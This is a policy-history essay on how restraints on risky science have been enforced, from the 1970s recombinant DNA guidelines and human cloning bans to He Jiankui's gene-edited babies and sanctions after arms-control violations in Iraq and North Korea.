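While diplomats were agreeing on a germ weapons treaty without inspectors, American biologists began to worry about accidents in their own laboratories. At a summer course in June 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford University, described a plan to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes, Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission. Pollack phoned Berg to talk him out of the experiment. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and dropped it.

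Any competent laboratory could soon do recombinant DNA work with ordinary equipment, so the rules could not depend on watching a few large plants.

### The pause of 1974

In 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told a conference about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy asked Berg to chair a committee. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria can pass on.

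The committee admitted that it was judging potential risks and had little evidence of real ones. It asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting.

Nobody had the power to enforce the pause. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that they universally observed it, and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. Nobody was looking for violations, which weakens this evidence. But the field was small, and a scientist gains little from a discovery he cannot publish. The pause also lasted only about seven months and covered a short list of experiments. Grace's history of the episode, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), reports that the committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

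### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They left biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and discussed how to keep new organisms inside the laboratory. On the last night Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained who might have to pay if an experiment hurt somebody. According to Grace, his talk frightened the scientists and pushed them towards agreeing on recommendations the next day. Three prominent biologists voted against the recommendations, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

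*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' report, concluded that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. But it recommended that scientists put off cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

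An NIH advisory committee met as soon as the conference ended and adopted the conference's draft as interim rules. In June 1976, the NIH issued its own guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

### Containing an experiment twice

The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment keeps organisms in the room. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by the NIH official Talbot, describes the four levels of physical containment.

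| Level | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital laboratory that grows germs from patients |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows into the laboratory and not out of it |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

Biological containment means using organisms that would probably die if they got out. At the lowest level, EK1, scientists used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, with approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2 and EK3 they had to weaken the bacteria further, for example by making them sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to send data to the NIH showing how few survived.

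The target for EK2 was that no more than one cell in 100 million should keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. A litre of well-grown *E. coli* contains about a trillion cells, so a spill of the whole litre could leave

10^12 × 10^-8 = 10,000 survivors

A 10-litre spill could leave 100,000, which is one reason to limit the volume.

A laboratory could sometimes use weaker physical containment if it used stronger biological containment, or the reverse. Random pieces of monkey or human DNA might contain hidden viruses, so most experiments with them required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria.

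### How an experiment got permission

A biologist who wanted to put a frog gene into *E. coli* first looked up the containment that the guidelines required for that type of experiment. She then described her plan to her university's biosafety committee, which checked her classification of the experiment, her laboratory and her training. The university signed an agreement certifying to the NIH that the work met the guidelines, and the NIH kept the agreement on file.

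Unusual experiments went to the NIH, where an advisory committee reviewed them and the director decided whether to allow them. The director also had to certify new plasmids before anyone could use them. The NIH still sorts experiments by who must approve them. Under the guidelines in NIH (2002), for example, cloning genes for the most lethal toxins requires approval from both the local committee and an NIH office.

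The penalty for breaking the guidelines was loss of funding. The guidelines were not law, but a federal agency could enforce them on the researchers it funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). At first they applied only to research the NIH funded. Other agencies soon adopted them, and the NIH later extended them to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH money for such work, even if someone else paid for the experiment. If one laboratory broke the rules, the NIH could stop funding that project and every other recombinant DNA project at the institution.

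A hypothetical example shows why the wider penalty mattered. Suppose a careless laboratory has a $200,000 grant, its university has $20 million in grants for similar work, and the NIH has a 5% chance of discovering a breach and cutting off all these grants. The laboratory's expected loss is $10,000, but the university's is $1 million. The university therefore has a strong reason to supervise its own scientists, so the NIH does not have to inspect them.

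The system relied on scientists to judge their own work, and they tended to be lenient. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another of Asilomar's organisers, all noticed colleagues who thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. The local committees consisted largely of the scientists' colleagues. In 1978 the NIH required each committee to include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

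### Rivals, reporters and an uncertified plasmid

The NIH office that ran the system described itself as "desperately understaffed", so other people did most of the monitoring. Scientists heard about one another's experiments at meetings and by telephone. When they published a paper reporting a cloned gene, they also had to explain how they had cloned it, so competitors could spot a forbidden method.

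The best-known breach took place at UCSF. In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, a plasmid that UCSF biologists had built, but the director had not yet certified it. The university heard about the approval by telephone, and Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, apparently took it to mean that he could start. He used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene, while his colleague Peter Seeburg used it to clone the growth hormone gene.

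Ullrich destroyed the insulin bacteria on 19 March, after his head of department had discussed the matter with the NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that the NIH certified in April. His laboratory's directors announced the success at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt. The public learned of that attempt on 30 September, when the journalist Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*.

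The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had worked so fast under such strict rules, since a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. It also reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the bacteria as soon as they realised their error, which is doubtful. Cook-Deegan writes in one place that Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, and in another that the group learned of the violation on 1 March. The group destroyed the bacteria about six weeks after the first date and more than two weeks after the second.

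The university and the NIH investigated and took "no further action". In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case questioned their findings and pointed to facts they had missed, though an appeals court later overturned his ruling that the university had misled the patent office. The breach was harmless, as the NIH certified pBR322 in July 1977 and it turned out to be safer than the plasmid Ullrich had used in its place.

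Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had followed the containment rules, but he fared worse over a missing form than the San Francisco group did over its uncertified plasmid. He had helped to write the guidelines but openly called the dangers imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request and found that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. His recombinant DNA grants were on hold for five months before investigators cleared him.

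Rivals and reporters were evidently quite good at noticing a famous result, but they would have been much less likely to notice a failed experiment or one that a company kept secret.

### What Martin Cline lost

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and the other in Italy. He broke the recombinant DNA guidelines, which covered molecules made with federal money wherever a scientist used them. He also broke the more important rules that protect people in medical experiments, which applied because of his university's agreement with the government.

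Cline resigned as department head and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigation report to his applications for NIH money and to any proposal involving recombinant DNA or human subjects. Cook-Deegan calls the punishment "swift and fair" and thinks the damage to Cline's reputation hurt most. He adds that nearly all molecular biologists would still recognise Cline's name more than 15 years later.

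The penalty was light compared with the prison terms some countries set for reproductive cloning, but it suited someone who had probably acted to win fame. It would have mattered far less to a doctor who had no grants and did not care what other scientists thought of him.

### Companies and the city of Cambridge

Drug and biotechnology companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have covered these companies, but none reached the floor of either house.

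The NIH therefore invited companies to comply voluntarily. From 1980 they could register their biosafety committees and submit experiments for approval, and the NIH promised to protect their trade secrets. Talbot counted 51 companies with registered committees by 1983. Some had asked for permission to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that made human insulin, growth hormone or interferon.

Grace found that companies apparently always followed the guidelines, and more rigorously than most universities. The companies had money to spend on safety, feared lawsuits, and knew that an accident could revive the bills in Congress. But the NIH did not inspect them, so outsiders had little way to discover an undisclosed violation.

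Some local governments did not want to rely on goodwill. In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on plans for recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city council asked for a six-month halt to experiments at the P3 and P4 levels and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony.

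The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council made the recommendation law in February 1977. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, residents had called for a city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules. Several other towns passed similar laws, as did New York State and Maryland.

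The Cambridge ordinance covered private laboratories, which the NIH could not regulate, and its enforcers monitored only laboratories. It did not drive companies away, since the city became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The ordinance shows that local inspection was workable, but not that it could have stopped recombinant DNA work nationally, because a company that disliked the rules could have moved to a town without any.

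### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on *E. coli* K-12. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some of the safest. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, usually to loosen them. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

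The people who judged the risk wanted to do the experiments, and critics could fairly object to that. But the NIH published its proposals, held hearings and paid for tests of the risk, and decades of work have since supported its judgement. The precautions deserve less credit than that judgement. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed, so they would have given less protection than expected if the danger had been real.

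This makes it debatable whether the episode counts as restraint. The pause certainly does, since scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do and could have done. The guidelines slowed more work than they stopped, although the first version banned some experiments. They still address one of the worries from 1974, since a scientist who wants to make a germ resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it must get permission from the NIH director. The NIH relaxed the other limits because the evidence changed, not because scientists were ignoring them.

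The case is much weaker evidence about permanent bans. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or had looked scientifically unsound. Grace doubts that the scientists would have halted a large part of the field on suspicion of danger alone, since many wanted to carry on and some thought nobody should ever constrain science. Light enforcement worked while the limits were temporary and most of the people bound by them thought them reasonable.

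### Gain-of-function research since 2025

American officials are again using funding conditions to control gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ new or stronger abilities. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend such funding in the United States until officials had written a new policy. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises the order, violators could lose eligibility for grants for five years. A breach by one scientist can count against the whole institution, as it could under the 1970s guidelines.

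The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that the NIH stopped taking applications for such work within days. The new policy took longer. In September, the American magazine Reason (2025) complained that the order's deadlines had passed without it, and saw signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

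The government finally released the policy on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. Examples in Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating one that is extinct. According to Baer's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), institutions must review and monitor their own research, certify that it complies, and report problems.

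Earlier rules applied mainly to a list of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that reviewers must now judge experiments by what they might lead to. This covers pathogens that nobody thought to list, but it requires reviewers to predict an experiment's result. Two honest committees may disagree, and a university with a lot of money at stake may refuse useful work as a precaution.

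The NIH is separately revising the guidelines it first issued in 1976. In 2025 it opened a review of its biosafety rules, aiming to extend them to biological hazards beyond recombinant DNA. Since June 2025 it has also required local biosafety committees to publish their meeting minutes, so that neighbours and rival scientists can see what the committees approve.

The NIH could supervise recombinant DNA work under the 1976 guidelines because it paid for so much of it. A complete funding ban gives up that influence. For most of the period after 1974, the government would not pay for research on in vitro fertilisation, and private clinics carried on with other money. According to a 1988 congressional study quoted by Cook-Deegan, the lack of funding deprived the government of its most direct means of influencing the field.

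The same could happen with dangerous germs. Private American laboratories that hold listed pathogens must register under the Select Agent Program, but a funding ban does not apply to them if they take no federal money. A funding ban would probably not have stopped the horsepox experiment either, since a drug company funded it and the scientists were in Canada.

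## Criminal law, licensing and professional refusal: human reproductive cloning

The private fertility clinics that grew up without federal research money are where somebody could clone a person. Because patients pay for the clinics' work, threatening to withhold grants has little effect. Governments that wanted to prevent cloning therefore made it a crime and left fertility regulators and the medical profession to watch for it.

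### One embryo, two uses

In February 1997, the public learned that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by nuclear transfer, using a body cell from an adult sheep and an egg with its nucleus removed. Stanford law professor Henry Greely reports in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that they failed about 250 times before succeeding.

The same method can serve two purposes when used with a human egg. In reproductive cloning, a doctor puts the embryo into a womb in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then destroy it by removing stem cells. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, points out that people who believe human life begins at fertilisation regard research cloning as reproductive too. That disagreement later caused the attempt at a global treaty to fail.

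For years nobody could make stem cells from cloned human embryos. A South Korean team claimed to have done so in 2004, but the work was fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon, which had used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its cloning research, succeeded in 2013. By then other scientists could turn skin cells into something like embryonic stem cells without using eggs. Research cloning lost much of its appeal, so few laboratories now have a legitimate reason to practise the hardest step in cloning a person.

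### The laws after Dolly

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 member states, drew up the first binding international ban. Its *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", living or dead, and allows no exceptions. The protocol sets up no inspectorate, so each country must enforce the ban through its own laws. The Council's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 ratifications and nine signatories that have not ratified. The Netherlands, one of the nine, declared that it takes "human being" to mean someone who has been born, an interpretation that does not rule out research on embryos.

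The chart does not reliably show where cloning is legal, because some countries that have not ratified the treaty ban cloning under their own laws. Germany never signed the treaty, but its 1990 embryo protection law already banned both kinds of cloning. France has not ratified it either, but under its criminal code anyone who clones a person faces up to 30 years in prison.

Britain, another country that never signed, had expected its fertility regulator to stop cloning by refusing licences. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the licensing law did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer. According to TSO's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, a summary from the official publisher, this left the regulator unable to impose a ban. Within three weeks Parliament passed the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place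 in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". Parliament repealed the Act in 2009, when a broader law that also rules out gene-edited embryos replaced it.

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning alone. Some governments wanted to ban research cloning too, because they feared that the narrower treaty would implicitly approve it. Countries with research programmes would not accept the wider ban, and after four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. It asks states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

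The declaration passed in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, China, France and India voted against it, though they all opposed reproductive cloning. According to the United Nations press release, Singapore's delegate regretted the outcome because there was "still unanimity that reproductive cloning should be banned". A narrow treaty was probably achievable, but some governments held out for a wider one and got neither. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, considered a binding ban again in 2008 and 2015 without result.

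The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that members of Congress from both parties introduced cloning bills after Dolly the sheep was cloned, but none became law. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in 1997, and more than a dozen states have passed bans. Since 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also claimed that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, as for an experimental drug. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA's authority covers cloning, but no court has ruled on the question. Genetic Literacy Project's *20 years after Dolly the sheep, human cloning is no closer* (2017) quotes Alta Charo, a law professor, as saying that nobody had ever applied for permission.

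Published counts of the countries that ban reproductive cloning vary widely. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* cites an early UNESCO count of fewer than 30. Masci (2017) gives more than 40, the Center for Genetics and Society's undated *Human Cloning Policies* about 46, and TechRadar's *20 years after Dolly the Sheep, what does the future hold* about 70. The counts differ partly because some countries passed laws later and partly because of different ways of counting. India, for instance, had only guidelines against reproductive cloning, and Israel had a moratorium, according to the country table in *Variations and voids*. The older counts also omit China, where implanting a cloned or gene-edited embryo has been punishable by up to seven years in prison since March 2021. A fair estimate is between 45 and 70 countries, well under half the world's countries.

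### Watching clinics instead of couples

Cloning a person requires a microscope with fine manipulators, an incubator, someone skilled at handling eggs, and a supply of eggs. The eggs are the closest to a chokepoint, because a woman must take hormones for days and then undergo a minor operation to provide a dozen or so. Fertility clinics have the equipment, the skills and the eggs, and many countries already require these clinics to be licensed.

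In Britain, clinics need licences to treat patients and to store or do research on eggs and embryos. Even storing eggs or sperm without a licence can bring two years in prison, according to RRM Academy, a teaching site that summarises the law. Inspectors visit a little over a hundred clinics. A clinic that cloned someone would put its licence at risk, and its doctors could go to prison and lose the right to practise. Embryologists and nurses would have good reason to report the cloning or refuse to help.

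The regulator does collect some personal information in a register of fertility treatments, which it keeps partly so that adults conceived with donated eggs or sperm can trace their origins. The register covers many patients, but not couples who conceive without a clinic. It would be of little use for catching a cloner, who could leave the embryo out of the records.

Where no law bans reproductive cloning, restraint depends mostly on the profession's refusal to take part. *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* (Lorenzi) reported that sixty-three science academies had called for a worldwide ban. The Center for Genetics and Society lists several national medical associations among the supporters of a ban, along with Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep. A scientist who tried to clone a child could expect ethics committees to reject the plan and journals to reject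 the paper. Rosario Isasi, a specialist in law and bioethics, told Medical Xpress (2016) that with these safeguards there was "no way to go into reproductive applications". Two years later, a scientist in China got round very similar safeguards to create gene-edited babies.

A birth is hard to hide, because pregnancy brings the mother into contact with midwives and doctors, and a sick newborn attracts specialists. The cloning itself is easier to hide, since a healthy clone looks like any other baby and nobody would think to compare its DNA with the donor's unless someone had talked.

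### Clonaid, Antinori and Zavos

The people who said they were cloning humans in the early 2000s constantly publicized their claims. The Raëlians, a religious group who believe that aliens told them to clone people, founded Clonaid in 1997. Clonaid ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA stopped the work there, and then moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children.

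Clonaid let nobody test the babies it claimed to have cloned, saying that it was protecting the families' privacy. Comparing a baby's DNA with the donor's would have shown within days whether the baby was a clone. A journalist who had agreed to arrange independent tests gave up when he got no access to the family. A Florida lawyer asked a court to appoint a guardian for Eve, one of the babies, and the judge dropped the case after Clonaid's president testified that the child was in Israel. Caulfield (2007) calls the affair a hoax.

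Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, and Panayiotis Zavos, his former partner in the United States, promised to clone a human within two years. Both later claimed pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. Zavos was still talking about his efforts in 2008, but Greely writes that people had stopped listening by then.

Scientists responded to these claims by asking for evidence and ignoring the claimants when none came. This works on people who want fame, since they must prove what they did, and in many countries the proof would also incriminate them. It would not expose a doctor who cloned a rich client and kept quiet. Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, finds no scientific evidence that anyone has cloned a person, but this is much less reassuring about people who would work in secret than about those who seek publicity.

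### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

The nearest real test involved editing embryos rather than cloning them. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos from couples in which the man had HIV, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Like a cloner, he needed eggs, an embryologist, a clinic and willing parents, and he faced much the same professional disapproval. He said it took 11 embryos and six attempts to produce a pregnancy. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child was born to another couple in 2019.

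Quite a few people knew about He Jiankui's plan, including several American scientists, some of whom had argued against it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and objected, but remained an adviser for months. As far as anyone has established, none of them alerted the Chinese authorities. Some said afterwards that they had felt bound by confidentiality or had not known whom to tell. Even a widely shared norm does little to stop violations if no one is responsible for receiving reports of them.

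Ethics review also failed. A Chinese court later found that the team had forged an approval document and that the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know they had been edited. In late November 2018 a reporter for MIT Technology Review found the experiment in a Chinese clinical trial registry and published the story, and news of the births followed within hours. Although China's government monitors its population more closely than almost any other, the public learned about the babies through the team's own registry filing.

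China punished He Jiankui fairly quickly. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. At the time, China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos but no criminal law aimed at it, so it added one in 2021. No leading journal was willing to publish the work.

He Jiankui left prison in 2022. According to *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni*, the Bosnian newspaper Avaz's account of a 2026 interview, he lives in a state-backed research centre north of Beijing, where an unnamed sponsor provides his flat and a bodyguard. The authorities have taken his passport. He says that he is working on gene editing again, to treat Alzheimer's disease and muscular dystrophy, but only in mice, and that a government-funded medical academy in Shenzhen has offered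 him a post. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American academic who has known him for years, thinks China now sees him as a potential asset. If Hurlbut is right, the deterrent is weaker than the prison sentence suggests.

A more recent scandal also raises doubts about how much China's ethics boards have improved. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that a girl died after an experimental treatment at a leading Shanghai hospital in 2025. Her parents say they paid $860,000 towards its development. The hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment was "definitely related" to her death, but the penalties were minor. Neither the doctors nor their institutions made the death public, and it was exposed by *Science* and the website Retraction Watch. The treatment did not involve embryos, so it broke no ban of this kind, but it depended on the same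 kind of committee.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Companies in the United States have begun to openly pursue the embryo editing that He Jiankui did in secret. His former wife, the Canadian entrepreneur Cathy Tie, founded one of them, Manhattan Genomics, in August 2025. According to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, which cites the *Guardian*, it closed four months later after a dispute between its founders, and she is now planning another company, Origin Genomics. Tie says she wants to prevent inherited diseases and that the main obstacle is now regulatory approval rather than technology. Another company, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 and says it will not try to start a pregnancy unless research shows editing is safe.

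These companies can legally edit embryos in a dish with private money in much of the United States. They cannot get permission to implant an edited embryo, because since 2015 Congress has repeatedly used the FDA's budget to stop the agency from considering such applications. A company could look for a clinic abroad, though it would have fewer places to choose from than a cloner would. *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2021) cites a survey in which 96 of 106 countries had laws, guidelines or other policies that bear on the subject. The technique is improving. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes researchers editing single-cell human embryos and other scientists worrying about where this would lead.

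### Was there much to prevent?

Nobody is known to have cloned a child, but this would be stronger evidence for the bans if many people had wanted to and could have done it safely. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that animal cloning seldom worked and often led to abnormal development. For primates it did not work at all with Dolly's method until January 2018, when a Chinese group announced two cloned macaques. These are the group's results and those of later Chinese work:

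| Cloned animals | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab-eating macaques, from fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2, both healthy |
| Crab-eating macaques, from adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2, both soon died |
| Crab-eating macaques, from a gene-edited monkey's cells (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaque, with the cells that form the placenta replaced (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1, which grew to adulthood |

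Suppose human cloning worked as well as the fetal-cell experiment, in which about one surrogate in ten had a live baby. A doctor would need seven women for an even chance of a birth and about 30 for a 95% chance. Copying an adult would require adult cells, which in 2018 produced no surviving infant from 42 surrogates. Few reputable doctors would attempt this even if it were legal.

Inefficiency also makes a secret harder to keep. If each woman has a 5% chance of telling someone who reports the doctor, the chance that at least one of 30 does so is

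1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

The figure is 5% if the technique works on the first woman. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that light enforcement has worked partly because the technology was bad, and that this advantage will shrink as the technology improves. The rhesus result, with one healthy animal from seven surrogates, may be an early sign of that improvement, although a single birth is weak evidence.

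Demand also seems to have been weak. Most infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different child. Greely still finds it odd that nobody has even announced a new attempt since cloned human embryos became possible, and he admits he has no explanation. Many countries have no ban, and there are still bereaved parents, ambitious scientists and egocentric billionaires who might want to try.

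Laws, clinics and professional rules stand in the way of embryo editing much as they do of cloning, but far more people want embryo editing. He Jiankui broke the ban on it within six years of the first paper proposing CRISPR as an editing tool. In the 13 years since Mitalipov's success, nobody is known to have tried to bring a cloned human embryo to birth. Most of that difference probably comes from safety and demand, not from the cloning laws. But in July 2026, nearly eight years after He's babies became public, McCarthy still described him as the only researcher known to have edited embryos for implantation. Investors are now paying for the research, so the absence of other known cases is harder to attribute to lack of interest.

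## Sanctions and force after a violation is found

No court can imprison a government for breaking a treaty, as a Chinese court could imprison He Jiankui, so other governments have to decide how to respond. In his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé complained that the debate on arms control concentrated on detecting violations and neglected what should happen next. He argued that the risk of getting caught will not deter a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the article at length. Iklé had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, that a violator must fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains.

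Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. A country restores the balance by, for example, building the same weapon the other side built in secret. He thought this prospect would deter few violators, who would see the bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

An invented example shows why. Suppose that a secret weapon is worth 10 points to a violator who gets away with it, and that inspectors catch 90% of violators. If the ones they catch lose only the weapon, cheating is still worth 1 point on average. To make it unprofitable, the punishment must cost the violator more than

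(0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1 points

If other governments carry out the punishment only one time in four, it must cost more than 4.4 points.

Iklé expected governments to hesitate to punish a violation. The injured country might have other policies that it did not want to put at risk, and people around the world soon forget violations. Punishment also hurts the governments that impose it, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warned. The table lists their five main options, from least to most severe.

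| Response | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Any government, or the inspectors' governing board | The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 |
| Referral | The IAEA's board | It reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 |
| Sanctions | The Security Council, or governments acting without it | The embargo on Iraq from 1990 to 2003 |
| Sabotage | One or two governments, in secret | The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 |
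| Attack | The Security Council can authorise one, but governments often act without it | Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 |

A government that detects a violation sometimes does not even complain. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study based on declassified American documents, finds that US leaders hid nuclear violations when they thought a country's progress was irreversible and would encourage others to cheat.

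### Iraq: an embargo, then a war

The Security Council cut off nearly all of Iraq's trade when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. After the Gulf War, it kept the embargo and made unrestricted oil sales conditional on disarmament. Inspectors destroyed many weapons. But in the summer of 1991, Iraqi officials secretly destroyed much of what they had hidden from the inspectors and kept few records, so they could not prove later that it was gone. They also lied about their biological weapons until 1995, which gave inspectors little reason to believe their other claims.

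Ordinary Iraqis suffered badly. Bombing had wrecked power stations and waterworks, and Iraq depended on oil exports but could sell hardly any oil. The embargo allowed food and medicine, but Iraq had little money for them until the UN's oil-for-food programme began deliveries in 1997. In 1999 a UNICEF survey seemed to show that child mortality had more than doubled in most of the country, and many people blamed sanctions for the deaths of half a million children. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli, who study population at the London School of Economics, argued in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the figures. They are probably right, but the poverty and malnutrition were real, and two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq resigned in protest.

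Foreign governments wanted the embargo to weaken Saddam, but it also strengthened his government's hold on Iraqis by leaving most of them dependent on his officials for food. Officials set up a ration system to share out scarce food and registered nearly every household. The register was so complete that Iraq used it to draw up the voter roll for the January 2005 election.

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a Pentagon-funded study, reports that the United States and Britain were the only permanent members of the Security Council that kept demanding full compliance. Several other members wanted to resume trade with Iraq. American policy also gave Saddam less reason to comply. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons.

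Inspections carried a risk for Saddam too. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used them to eavesdrop on his security services. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They count Iraq among the cases where this tension undermined arms control.

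Inspectors withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days for obstructing inspections. Koch and colleagues find that the strikes were counterproductive. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They had found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons by the time the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. American investigators then searched for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had no such stocks and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, though they found some old chemical shells. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years after the invasion.

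Koch and colleagues write that the 2003 Iraq war "certainly resolved the compliance issues" but that "the price was enormous". They are right about the price, but the inspections and the embargo had already largely disarmed Iraq, so the war had little left to resolve. Iklé worried that violators would go unpunished, whereas in 2003 governments punished a violation that was mostly over, because they could not tell that it was or did not wait to find out.

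### North Korea: a correct accusation

When its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Part of any batch of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so a laboratory can work out when someone separated it. IAEA samples from the Yongbyon nuclear site indicated at least three separations, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted, but nobody knew whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

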